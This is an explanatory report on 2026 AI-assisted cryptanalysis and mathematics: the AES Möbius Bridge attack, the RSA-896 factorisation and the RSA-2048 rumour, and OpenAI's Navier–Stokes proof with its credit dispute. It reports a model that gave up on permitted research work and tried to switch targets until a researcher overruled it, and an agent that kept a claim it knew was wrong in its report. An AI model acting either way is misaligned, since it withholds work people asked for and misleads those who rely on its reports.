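The method relies on the way AES's designers built the S-box. It treats a byte as a member of a number system with 256 elements, replaces it with its reciprocal, and then applies a fixed transformation that is simple at the level of bits. Because of the reciprocal, a difference *d* on the table's side of the comparison and the corresponding value *g* on the ciphertext side satisfy

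*g* = *s*² · (1/*d*) ⊕ *s*

where *s* is an unknown byte that is the same for the whole collection of values. Mathematicians call a function of this form a Möbius transformation. If the table side uses 1/*d* instead of *d*, the two collections differ only by a scale factor, *s*², and a shift, *s*.

An example with ordinary numbers shows how to cancel both the scale and the shift. Multiplying 1, 3 and 7 by 4 and adding 2 gives 6, 14 and 30. Subtracting neighbours removes the shift of 2, leaving gaps of 8 and 16 where the original gaps were 2 and 4. Dividing the second gap by the first then removes the scale factor of 4, giving 2 in both cases.

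In the attack, the values on the two sides are in different orders, so there is no way to tell which gaps to compare. Mythos Preview's first fingerprint therefore raises the difference between every pair of values to a power and adds up the results. Suitable ratios between the sums for different powers do not depend on *s* or on the order of the values.

The same idea cannot remove a second guess. According to Nasr and Carlini, the cipher mixes the other eight key bytes with their neighbours before they reach the comparison point, so the simple relation no longer holds.

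### A gain of 200 to 800 times

Skipping 256 guesses would make the attack 256 times faster if the new fingerprint took no more work to compute than the old one. But computing it directly takes so much more work that the whole attack becomes slightly slower than before. The rest of the gain came from reducing that work. Nasr and Carlini measure work in table look-ups and count 160 look-ups as one encryption.

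| Version of the attack | Look-ups per fingerprint | Total time in encryptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 attack | 1,280 | 2^99 |
| Möbius Bridge, calculated directly | about 2^19 | 2^99.7 |
| With a table of powers | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| With guesses in a better order | 973 | 2^90.6 |
| With stored partial decryptions | 540 | 2^89.75 |
| With a second kind of fingerprint | 395 | 2^89.3 |

The table of powers works because the sums over pairs reduce to sums over single values, and one look-up can fetch all the powers of a value. The attacker can reuse most of the previous calculation by ordering the guesses so that each differs from the last in one S-box input. For the second kind of fingerprint, the attacker rescales and shifts each collection into a standard position before comparing it.

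The reduction from 2^99 to 2^91.4 is a factor of about 200, and the reduction from 2^99 to 2^89.3 is a factor of about 800. The second factor exceeds 256 because the later steps also make each fingerprint take less work to compute than in the 2013 attack.

Matthew Green called the result a modest constant-factor improvement and doubted how real the speed-up was, since an analysis on paper may not hold up once somebody works out every detail. Nasr and Carlini's timings partly answer this objection. They timed single steps of both attacks on the same machine and multiplied by the number of steps. They estimated that the new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published. When they added their own optimisations to the older attack where these applied, the new attack was about 115 times faster. The second figure is a fairer estimate of the bridge's own contribution, although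 it may be slightly low because the timed program left out one of the savings in the table above.

A bigger problem is that the headline figure excludes the work of producing the 2^105 encrypted messages the attacker still needs. This takes 64 times as many encryptions as the whole 2^99 calculation that follows. If those encryptions are counted, the new method reduces the total by less than 2 per cent. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that by the usual measure, the largest of data, time and memory, the attack "has not improved". Leurent and Pernot's earlier table of the best seven-round attacks lists the 2013 attack with a time of 2^105 rather than 2^99, presumably for this reason.

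A second version of the attack trades data for memory. It lowers the largest resource requirement from 2^99 in the corresponding 2013 version to 2^96.3, a factor of about 6.5. This is an improvement by the stricter measure, but much smaller than the factor of 200 to 800.

### Why AES remains safe

*An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an outside walkthrough of the result, calculates that just transmitting 2^105 blocks at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years. The attacker would also have to choose all the messages and persuade the key's owner to encrypt them under that one key. Even after obtaining the data, an attacker with a machine doing 10^12 encryptions a second would need about 24 million years to finish the calculation.

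The attack works on a version of AES with seven rounds instead of the full ten. The best attacks on all ten rounds are only about four times faster than trying every key, and the new result does not improve on them.

### The prompts

At first Claude did not seriously attempt the problem. According to Anthropic, early runs on five to seven rounds ended with Claude reporting that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". A researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". Claude then rewrote its own scaffold with instructions to look for genuinely new ideas and made some progress on six rounds.

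The researcher then asked why Claude was not working on seven rounds. Over the next three days, Claude produced several hundred million tokens, the word fragments in which language models write, and received three more substantive messages. In the first, the researcher told it to look for new attacks instead of simple ones. In the second, he or she refused to let it switch to a different cipher. The third repeated that the aim was proper research and not "low hanging fruit". The idea for the Möbius Bridge came at the end of those three days. A few days later, after about a billion tokens and roughly $100,000 in computing costs, the attack was in its published form.

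Nasr and Carlini write that the improvements were discovered "autonomously via a large language model fully end to end". This seems a fair description of the mathematics, because none of the messages contains a cryptographic idea and Anthropic says its researchers were not experts in cryptography.

The researcher did, however, use the messages to choose the cipher and the number of rounds, rule out easier targets, decide what would count as success, and overrule the model when it tried to stop. Without this help, the project would probably have ended with no result, but the help contributed nothing to the result's content. The three-level scale used for Aletheia does not describe this combination well.

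Encouraging a model this way takes little effort, and a scaffold could do it automatically. But it helps only if there is an improvement to find on the cipher. If there isn't, the same messages would lead to a large bill or, worse, a plausible false claim from a model pushed to produce something publishable. Anthropic does not report how often its researchers pressed a model in this way and got nothing.

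### The chain of thought

The short messages were also a small part of what the agents had to read. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) covers the run in which the central idea first appeared. Mythos Preview rewrote the original transcript for clarity and summarised the programs and their output, so the document is weaker evidence than the raw log would be.

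The run started with a long brief for an "inventor" agent. Claude probably wrote at least part of the brief, since it had rewritten the scaffold. The agent's task was to invent a new family of attacks on six-round AES, as original as differential cryptanalysis had been in 1990. The brief listed nine possible directions and ruled out five established families of attack, including meet-in-the-middle, as the main approach. The agent had 24 hours, 30 processor cores and notes from earlier agents that had tried about 200 variants of known attacks without beating the best published ones.

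From these notes, the agent saw that the four previous inventors had all studied properties based on addition. None had used multiplication in the S-box's number system. It decided to follow the cross-ratio, a quantity from geometry that combines four values *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

(*a* − *c*)(*b* − *d*) / ((*a* − *d*)(*b* − *c*))

Adding the same key byte to all four values or replacing each value with its reciprocal leaves the cross-ratio unchanged, but the rest of the S-box does not preserve it. The agent found that the resulting pattern lasted two rounds instead of the four requested in the brief, and concluded that the cross-ratio was useful for explaining AES but not for attacking it.

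Later agents read its report and turned the idea into part of a meet-in-the-middle attack, one of the families the brief had excluded. As with HAWK, other agents succeeded with an idea that one agent had dismissed.

The document also shows why such reports need checking. In its final review, the agent found that its claim about how many round keys the cross-ratio could bypass was "wrong as stated". It considered correcting the claim but left it in the report because the passage was speculative and could be read more charitably.

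### Checking an attack that nobody can run

The model needed only tens of hours for the core idea, but Nasr and Carlini spent hundreds of hours on validation. The $100,000 does not include their time. They designed the tests and had a language model run them, so the checking was not fully independent of AI.

They first ran the complete attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key, and it recovered all 50 keys they tried. It needed 1/64 as many table look-ups as the 2013 method, as expected for a cipher with six-bit "bytes", and took an average of 38 seconds per key instead of 680.

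On seven-round AES-128 itself, the program again recovered 50 keys out of 50, but with two shortcuts. It built only the one table entry that the correct key should match, and it used the key to pick out the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would need 2^105 plaintexts to find. The test shows that the parts of the attack work together at full size, but not how often wrong guesses would match a full table by accident.

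To estimate that, Nasr and Carlini took one key and tried all 2^32 possible values of four of its bytes. Only the correct value matched. They also computed fingerprints for three billion random collections of values. A similar test found a defect that an argument on paper had missed. One form of the first fingerprint provided only about 85 bits of information to distinguish collections, but the attack needed about 91. The final attack uses the second kind of fingerprint, which does not have this defect.

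Nasr and Carlini also proved in Lean that accidental matches are extremely rare, but the theorem applies to a slightly different case. It covers the whole fingerprint, while the attack stores only the first 13 bytes, and it assumes that wrong guesses produce random values. They say that their estimate depends on the measurements, not on this proof.

Several specialists commented on a draft, including all three people who published the 2010 attack and two of the three who published the 2013 attack. They did not necessarily endorse every figure, but they would probably have noticed a basic error in the bridge. Some details remain unresolved. For instance, the paper gives the size of the 2013 attack's table as 2^88 entries in one place and 2^80 in another, although the difference hardly affects the total.

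Green argues that checking is now the bottleneck. In his experience, models are good at producing real results but much better at producing misleading ones that look real. A theoretical speed-up takes experts time to check, even when it comes with a Lean proof. Nasr and Carlini agree that checking is slow, and estimate that they could have written their paper ten times faster if a computer could have checked the attack without running it.

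Specialists in AES would surely have needed less than a month, but there are few of them, and a laboratory can start another week-long run whenever it likes. Most runs that produce a convincing paper would need the same scrutiny, including those whose claims turn out false.

### A similar idea from human cryptographers

The best outside support for the Möbius Bridge is *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on a preprint archive on 29 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement. The paper uses the same quantity that the inventor agent had studied, applies it to the same 2013 attack, and reports savings in both time and memory.

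Their abstract does not mention Anthropic's work. The paper also contains two other new techniques and a new way to distinguish four-round AES from a random permutation. They could hardly have written all this in a day, so they probably had the idea independently. If so, their paper supports the principle behind the bridge, but not Nasr and Carlini's exact complexity estimates.

Bao and colleagues note that mathematicians had thoroughly studied the underlying properties of reciprocals, but that nobody had examined their use in this kind of attack. Mythos Preview therefore found a new use for known mathematics, as it did with HAWK. In both cases, human specialists published closely related work within days.

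### LEA, Serpent and other ciphers

Anthropic's researchers also used Mythos Preview to attack other weakened ciphers, and two of the attacks are practical to run. One is on LEA, a 24-round cipher that is part of an international standard and is designed for low-power devices. The best published attack on 13 rounds of LEA needs 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 operations. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts, or about 17 gigabytes of data, and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer.

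The other attack recovers the key of Serpent-128, a finalist in the competition that produced AES, when the cipher is reduced from 32 rounds to six. Published attacks needed more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. Anthropic calls the new attack practical but gives no figures for it.

Both results would turn a theoretical attack into a practical one, a much larger step than the improvement on AES. Outsiders could also check them more easily, but only if they had the programs. In late August 2026, Anthropic's announcement still linked to no paper or code for either attack, so outsiders had less evidence for these two than for the AES attack, which nobody can run. The company had promised full results on LEA after more work on how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, and how it extends to 14 rounds.

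Anthropic also reports gains of less than a factor of ten in attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. It has not published the details needed to tell whether gains that small would remain if operations were counted differently.

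## RSA: an 896-bit factorisation and an unfounded rumour

The attacks on HAWK and AES each needed a mathematical step that nobody had published, but Anthropic's next cryptographic record used a method that is decades old. On 19 September 2026 Steve Weis, the engineer who co-wrote the HAWK paper, used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number that had been a public challenge for more than twenty years. It is the largest challenge number of its kind that anyone has publicly factored. Ten weeks later, his success contributed to a rumour that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, the encryption behind much of online banking. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened.

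### Why RSA depends on factoring

RSA is named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, who invented it in 1977. Its public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes *p* and *q*. Suppose *p* = 5 and *q* = 11, so that *N* = 55, and the public exponent is 3. To encrypt the number 2, the sender calculates 2^3 = 8. The receiver raises 8 to a private exponent, 27, divides by 55, and gets 2 as the remainder. The receiver can calculate the private exponent from the primes, because 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 40. Anyone who can factor 55 can do the same. In RSA-2048, *N* has 617 digits, and nobody knows how to factor such a number on existing computers.

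Factoring *N* is enough to break RSA, but Cook points out in *New RSA number factored* that it may not be necessary. The Russian article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google DeepMind's agents improved an attack that forges signatures without factoring the key. The attack works on 1024-bit keys when the attacker controls about half of the signed block. In a test, the forgery took less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key.

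RSA's inventors founded a company that published a list of challenge numbers in 1991 and offered prizes for factoring them. RSA-896 was still unfactored in 2003, when MathWorld listed its prize as $75,000, but the contest ended long before Weis factored it. Some of the names count decimal digits and others count bits, so RSA-260 is a larger number than RSA-768. Cryptographers use factoring records to decide how long keys should be, as *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) explains.

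A factorisation is also very easy to check. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two 135-digit primes, and anybody can multiply them. Claude could not have recalled the primes from its training data, since nobody had published them.

### The number field sieve

*Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, reports that Weis used the number field sieve, the fastest publicly known method for large numbers of this kind. It also attributes the year's records to graphics-processor (GPU) versions of CADO-NFS, a free program from the French research institute Inria. Laboratories train AI models on GPUs too.

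The basic idea is older than the number field sieve and works on small numbers. To factor 1649, we can square 41 and 43 and subtract 1649 from each result, which leaves 32 and 200. Neither is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by 1649 leaves 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1649, which means 1649 divides their difference, (114 − 80)(114 + 80) = 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

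This worked because 32 and 200 have only the small prime factors 2 and 5, which made it easy to see that their product is a square. To factor a large number, a computer searches for a huge number of such relations, a stage called sieving. It then solves an enormous system of linear equations to find a selection whose product is a square. The number field sieve does this with algebraic number fields, which keep the numbers smaller and so more likely to have only small factors.

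Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, set the previous record on 3 September 2026 by factoring the 862-bit RSA-260. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that he collected 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and produced a matrix of about 656 million rows. The computation took roughly 4,900 GPU-days, including 3,813 for sieving and 467 for linear algebra.

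| Number | Bits | Date | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | 2,700 processor-core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 | about 30 GPU-years |

Lu factored another challenge number, RSA-270, in November. It has 270 digits, like RSA-896, but is one bit shorter, so Weis kept the record.

### What Claude did and what it cost

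Weis writes that he factored the number "with Claude", which could mean that Claude wrote the GPU code, chose parameters, ran the cluster, or did all of these. Lu's use of AI is better documented. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, helped him write and optimise GPU code, tune parameters and organise the computation, and he stresses that there was no new mathematical attack. If Claude did similar work for Weis, it contributed skilled programming but no cryptanalytic idea.

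Even Lu's role was unclear at first. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, published before his technical account, said he had seemingly used no AI and presumably tried primes at random. Random guessing could not have worked, because there are more than 10^127 primes with 130 digits.

According to the tracker, the RSA-896 computation took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs. It used about 30 GPU-years in total, an average of around 1,100 GPUs at a time. Lu valued his computation at about $414,000. At the same price per GPU-day, Weis's would have cost about $900,000, although the two may have used different chips. They also may not have paid market prices. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) says that Weis used idle GPUs, and a post by Lu quoted on Hacker News describes spare capacity with "no marginal cost".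 A commenter there objected that a busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one.

### A better program and more chips

A factoring record can come from a new algorithm, a better implementation of an old one, or more hardware. RSA-896 was factored without a new algorithm. Most of the improvement in implementation came with RSA-260, for which Lu estimates that he cut the resources needed for sieving in practice about tenfold compared with the best publicly known work. The idea of moving the sieve to GPUs also already existed. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes doing so for one computationally demanding step when the record was still 768 bits.

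The step from RSA-260 to RSA-896 looks mostly like more hardware. The number field sieve's cost grows roughly as

exp(1.923 (ln *N*)^(1/3) (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

where ln is the natural logarithm. By this formula, RSA-896 should take about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, and the reported GPU-years rose by a factor of 2.2. Any further gain in efficiency was therefore small, unless the chips differed a great deal.

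The same formula shows how far RSA-2048 is from the record.

| Size of *N* | ln *N* | ln ln *N* | Exponent in the formula | Work compared with RSA-896 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 621 | 6.43 | 56.7 | 1 |
| 1,024 bits | 710 | 6.56 | 60.1 | 30 |
| 2,048 bits | 1,420 | 7.26 | 81.0 | 3.5 × 10^10 |

The last figure is *e* raised to the difference between 81.0 and 56.7. Multiplying it by Weis's 30 GPU-years gives about 10^12 GPU-years, so a million GPUs would need a million years. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the formula leaves out lower-order terms, memory and the difficulty of spreading the linear algebra over many machines. By Cook's equations, a 2048-bit key is about 2^34 times as hard to factor as RSA-260, which is roughly a fifth of the ratio the formula above gives. An error of that size would still leave factoring RSA-2048 far from feasible.

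At the current record, engineering improvements that made the program ten times faster would add only about 85 bits to the largest number that the same hardware can factor in the same time. Reaching 2,048 bits would take ten or eleven such improvements in a row. Factoring an old 1024-bit key, however, would take about 30 times the work of RSA-896. That is about 900 GPU-years, or a little over five months on 2,048 GPUs running constantly. At Lu's prices, it would cost about $28 million, which a government could afford.

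A new algorithm could change the formula. Reducing the constant 1.923 to 1.5 would make factoring a 2048-bit number about 55 million times easier without any new chips. But a new algorithm can be useless in practice. On 25 November 2026, Google published a paper by Cogentic, a system of agents built on its Gemini 4 model, that claims the first improvement since 1992 in the proven time limit for factoring. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that the analysis of the number field sieve relies on unproven assumptions, and that Cogentic's paper is an attempt to remove that weakness.

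The new limit has the same form as the formula above, but with 105 in place of 1.923. For a 2048-bit number, it is about 2^6,400 operations, compared with about 2^146 for the 1992 limit, again ignoring lower-order terms. The new limit is lower than the 1992 limit only when *N* has more than about 60 trillion bits. Specialists had not yet checked the proof when Google released it, but even a correct proof would not endanger any RSA key.

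### How the rumour spread

The rumour grew out of remarks by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who used to work at OpenAI. On 24 November he wrote in a comment on his blog that he had heard "many, many rumors" that OpenAI or Anthropic was keeping secret "Factoring in P", an algorithm that factors in polynomial time, but that he did not know how much to believe them. Another Russian article, *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026), reports that he later struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. But he also said he was "virtually certain" that the laboratories had some cryptographic bombshell.

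On 27 November Aaronson wrote, more specifically, that the laboratories would soon release a major theoretical result in cryptanalysis, and that it would not put present systems in immediate danger. Both statements fit what Anthropic published three days later. By then, however, the rumour was no longer about a theoretical result. On 28 November an app developer, Franz Bruckhoff, posted that he had heard that a frontier laboratory had "cracked 2048-bit RSA", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

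Two ambiguous events on 29 November made the story seem more credible. First, Weis shared a link to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers that advises researchers on how to disclose a break. CoinGape's *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi* reports that onlookers connected the link with his work on RSA-896 and assumed that RSA-2048 had been broken. Weis then clarified that the panel was independent and "not an Anthropic group", according to The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026). Second, hours after he posted the link, an organiser of a cryptography workshop at MIT renamed a session from "Understanding the Anthropic results" to "Discussion". The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* says that the change added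 to the speculation.

Elon Musk then replied to Bruckhoff's post, "I've heard this from a few people." He named neither the laboratory nor his sources. If those people had all read the same posts, their repeating the story was not further evidence for it. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called such claims "just plain irresponsible" and said that a real break would cause a security crisis unlike anything in recent history.

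Germany's federal cybersecurity agency announced on Monday, 30 November, that its cryptographers were reviewing the claims, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). Metz reports in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* that Anthropic's stock price rose 15 per cent amid the rumours, though the company's other recent claims in mathematics may have contributed. Cryptocurrency holders also worried, although Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies do not depend on RSA.

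### How it ended

The rumour faded before Anthropic published anything. On 30 November Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer who had obtained the forthcoming paper, wrote that the result was significant but "does not concern RSA", and called the rumour silly. He also posted a hash, or fingerprint, of the paper's title so that people could later confirm he had seen it. Within an hour another researcher, Michael Debono, had posted a title about quantum algorithms for lattices that had the same fingerprint. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a US government source also described the work as theoretical. That evening Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, none of which threatens RSA.

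Governments nevertheless kept pressing organisations to replace RSA, and on 2 December the US National Security Agency issued an advisory urging a move to post-quantum cryptography. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, attributes the advisory to unpublished findings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the four papers. If so, the laboratories had more than they had released, but this does not mean they had a program that factors 2048-bit numbers. Musk himself wrote on 4 December that there was "no immediate risk".

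A laboratory that could factor such numbers could easily prove it without revealing its method. It could publish the two prime factors of the 2048-bit number on the challenge list, which anyone could check in seconds. Nobody has done so. This does not rule out a secret method, but a public claim could be checked directly, without relying on second-hand reports.

### The criticism of Anthropic's silence

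The Block reported that Kobeissi asked on 1 December why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left "random folks like me" to reassure people. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the silence of all the laboratories had made the affair "a clown show". Tom's Hardware suggested that a laboratory might gain publicity by not responding to such a rumour. The rise in Anthropic's stock price makes that suspicion understandable, but it is not evidence that the company stayed silent for publicity.

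Anthropic's closest thing to a reply was its announcement of 30 November, a day before Kobeissi's complaint. In it, the company said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems and that it had tested whether they could be extended to threaten widely used schemes. This addressed the fear but did not explain the delay. Anthropic had given drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publication, which is a good reason to keep the details confidential for a while.

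It is a weaker reason for saying nothing about RSA. Kobeissi ruled RSA out in one sentence without giving away the result, and Anthropic could have done the same on 29 November. A company that always denies false rumours will seem to confirm a true one when it stays silent. But banks and governments were already asking whether their encryption still worked, so a short denial would probably have been worth that risk.

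## The Navier–Stokes claim and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had previously solved only one of the seven. Anyone can check a factorisation in seconds, but OpenAI's proof is 166 pages long, and in November mathematicians had still not fully vetted it. Four weeks after the claim, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model. Most experts who have commented think the Navier–Stokes proof is right, but they disagree about whose ideas it rests on and who should check the other manuscripts.

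### The problem and its four versions

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If the density is constant, they are

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = ν∆*u* − ∇*p* + *f*  and  ∇·*u* = 0

where *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and *f* is an external force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The second equation keeps the parcel's volume constant.

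Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid motion that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a singularity or blow-up. Viscosity works against this by smoothing out differences in speed. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so the equations would no longer describe it at a singularity. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody could show that they always stay smooth.

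Clay's official problem statement has four versions, and a proof of any one would count as a solution. Versions A and B state that, with no external force, motion that starts smooth stays smooth forever, either in unlimited space or in a box that repeats in all directions. Versions C and D allow a smooth external force and state that the motion can break down in those two settings. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D.

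Because C includes a force, A and C could both be true. Even if OpenAI's proof is correct, a fluid with no external force might stay smooth for ever. Scientific American reports that the problem as written is solved, but that many experts had imagined it without a force. The method relies so heavily on the force that it may not extend to the unforced case, and some mathematicians may call the result a loophole.

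### A vortex that speeds up as it shrinks

The difficulty is finding a motion that blows up while the force behind it stays smooth. If any force is allowed, making the equations blow up is easy. A mathematician can write down any motion, put it into the first equation and calculate the *f* that would produce it. But if the speed becomes infinite, the force usually does too.

OpenAI's solution starts with a fluid at rest. A vortex forms and spirals inward, stretching thin and spinning faster as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. As a simplified example, suppose a region of fluid shrinks to half its width in every direction while its speed doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth and the square of its speed rises fourfold, so its kinetic energy halves. Repeating this step increases the speed without limit, while the kinetic energy halves each time.

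The forces are harder to control. The term (*u*·∇)*u* is roughly the speed squared divided by the width, and the viscosity term is roughly the speed divided by the width squared, so both grow eightfold at each step. These huge terms have to cancel very precisely to leave a smooth force. The real vortex also stretches, so its proportions are different, but OpenAI describes the same kind of cancellation as the main technical challenge.

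### 10,000 agents and their managers

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Different groups received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

The agents also tried some easier problems. Nearly 100 of them worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and found a blow-up with no external force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas, and shared these between groups. They also switched to a later version of the model.

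The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens. In his blog post *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) cites an estimate that the computing cost more than $10 million. That is plausible, since the attack on seven-round AES used about a billion tokens and cost roughly $100,000, and at that rate 130 billion tokens would cost about $13 million.

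OpenAI's staff therefore did more than the researcher who kept telling Claude to continue with AES. They chose which partial results to build on and which groups should see them. OpenAI says the mathematical content of these prompts came from the agents' own work. If so, the core of the proof is the AI's work, but it did not come from a single model answering a single question.

### Expert review so far

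Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct. In November, Gulf News reported much the same opinion but warned that nobody had fully vetted the proof. Clay requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal followed by two years of scrutiny, so it could not recognise a solution before late 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

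The Lean proof is a good reason for confidence if its final statement matches Clay's. A commenter on Woit's blog worried that the conclusion might be hidden in the code as an axiom. This is easy to rule out, because Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses. But a person has to check that the definitions match those of ordinary mathematics.

Mathematicians from Cambridge and King's College London did some of this work and found two discrepancies between the written explanation and the Lean code, according to Elbadil's *معايير الرياضيات تتجاوز حلول الذكاء الاصطناعي الحالية* (2026). The theorem may still be true and the Lean proof valid. But where the explanation and the code differ, Lean has not checked the written argument, so referees still have to check the paper itself.

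The paper is also hard to learn from. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. People hoped that a solution would settle the question and also provide tools for understanding complicated flows such as turbulence, but nobody has yet extracted such tools from OpenAI's proof.

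### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

The idea of using a force to produce a blow-up was several years old. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had used rough forces to construct blow-ups in related equations. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, set out to extend that programme to smooth forces. They worked privately and used several language models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

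The day before OpenAI's announcement, the pair released blow-up results with smooth forces for three systems, including the Euler equations. They also mentioned an unfinished result on a version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity. Buckmaster says they had the Euler result by 15 August and had checked it in Lean by 22 August. Both dates are before OpenAI started training its new model.

Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI tackled Navier–Stokes after learning that the pair had used a particular method on a related problem. He finds the choice of approach suspicious because hardly anyone he knew was working on the problem using a smooth force, and he does not think a model would find that approach in a few days from the problem statement alone. He also says OpenAI first told him that the model had received only the problem statement, and that he later learned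 how much the staff had organised. In its published account, OpenAI confirms that its staff did much more than enter the statement.

Buckmaster's most serious concern is that OpenAI's model may have been trained on the drafts he and Alpöge put into Codex throughout the project. According to Scientific American, he says that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, told him the model had not looked up user data but would not say whether it had been trained on such data. Buckmaster does not claim to know that it was. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that he also accuses OpenAI of pressing him to leave Alpöge uncredited because of Alpöge's employer.

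OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The rumour had led OpenAI to believe that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it offered to release the results at the same time and recognise the pair's priority. It now recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force, but says that the proofs differ significantly and that its own Euler result is for the equations without a force.

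OpenAI has a reasonable case that it didn't copy the idea. Clay's statement of the problem mentions the route through a force, and the company says it assigned agents to all four versions, so it could have found the idea without a leak. Copying a forced result would also be an odd way to get its unforced Euler result.

Despite the denial, OpenAI says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. A draft with the names removed still contains the mathematics, so training on it carries the risk of "subconscious plagiarism" that the Aletheia team described.

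Comparing the proofs may not settle the matter either. Buckmaster and Alpöge built on published papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which OpenAI's agents could also have read in their cached copy of the internet, so a shared idea could have come from those papers. The best evidence would be a record of the model's training data, which only OpenAI has. An outside auditor could examine it without publishing anybody's drafts.

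OpenAI says the rumour prompted the whole effort. Knowing that somebody has solved a problem helps a competitor decide where to spend $10 million, even if the competitor knows nothing about the method. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had seen rumours on the internet. Woit could not find any from as early as 1 September.

A proof can therefore be correct and its theorem new while the origin of its ideas remains disputed, and a Lean check cannot show where the ideas came from. The quantum computing pioneer Peter Shor pointed out in a comment on Woit's post that this happens between people too. He knew of a researcher who described a problem and an approach to somebody at another university, who soon posted a similar result. Other commenters criticised Buckmaster and Alpöge. One thought Buckmaster should have collaborated with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and complained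 that Alpöge had not released his own prompts for earlier results.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the practical issue as whether researchers can safely use an AI laboratory's tools for unpublished work. For now, mathematicians who worry about this have good reason to insist on an arrangement that keeps their drafts out of training, as the contributors to First Proof did.

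### What OpenAI released in October

On 21 September, OpenAI said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its new model had resolved more than 100 further long-standing problems. The company did not name them, so people working on an old open problem could not tell whether it was among them.

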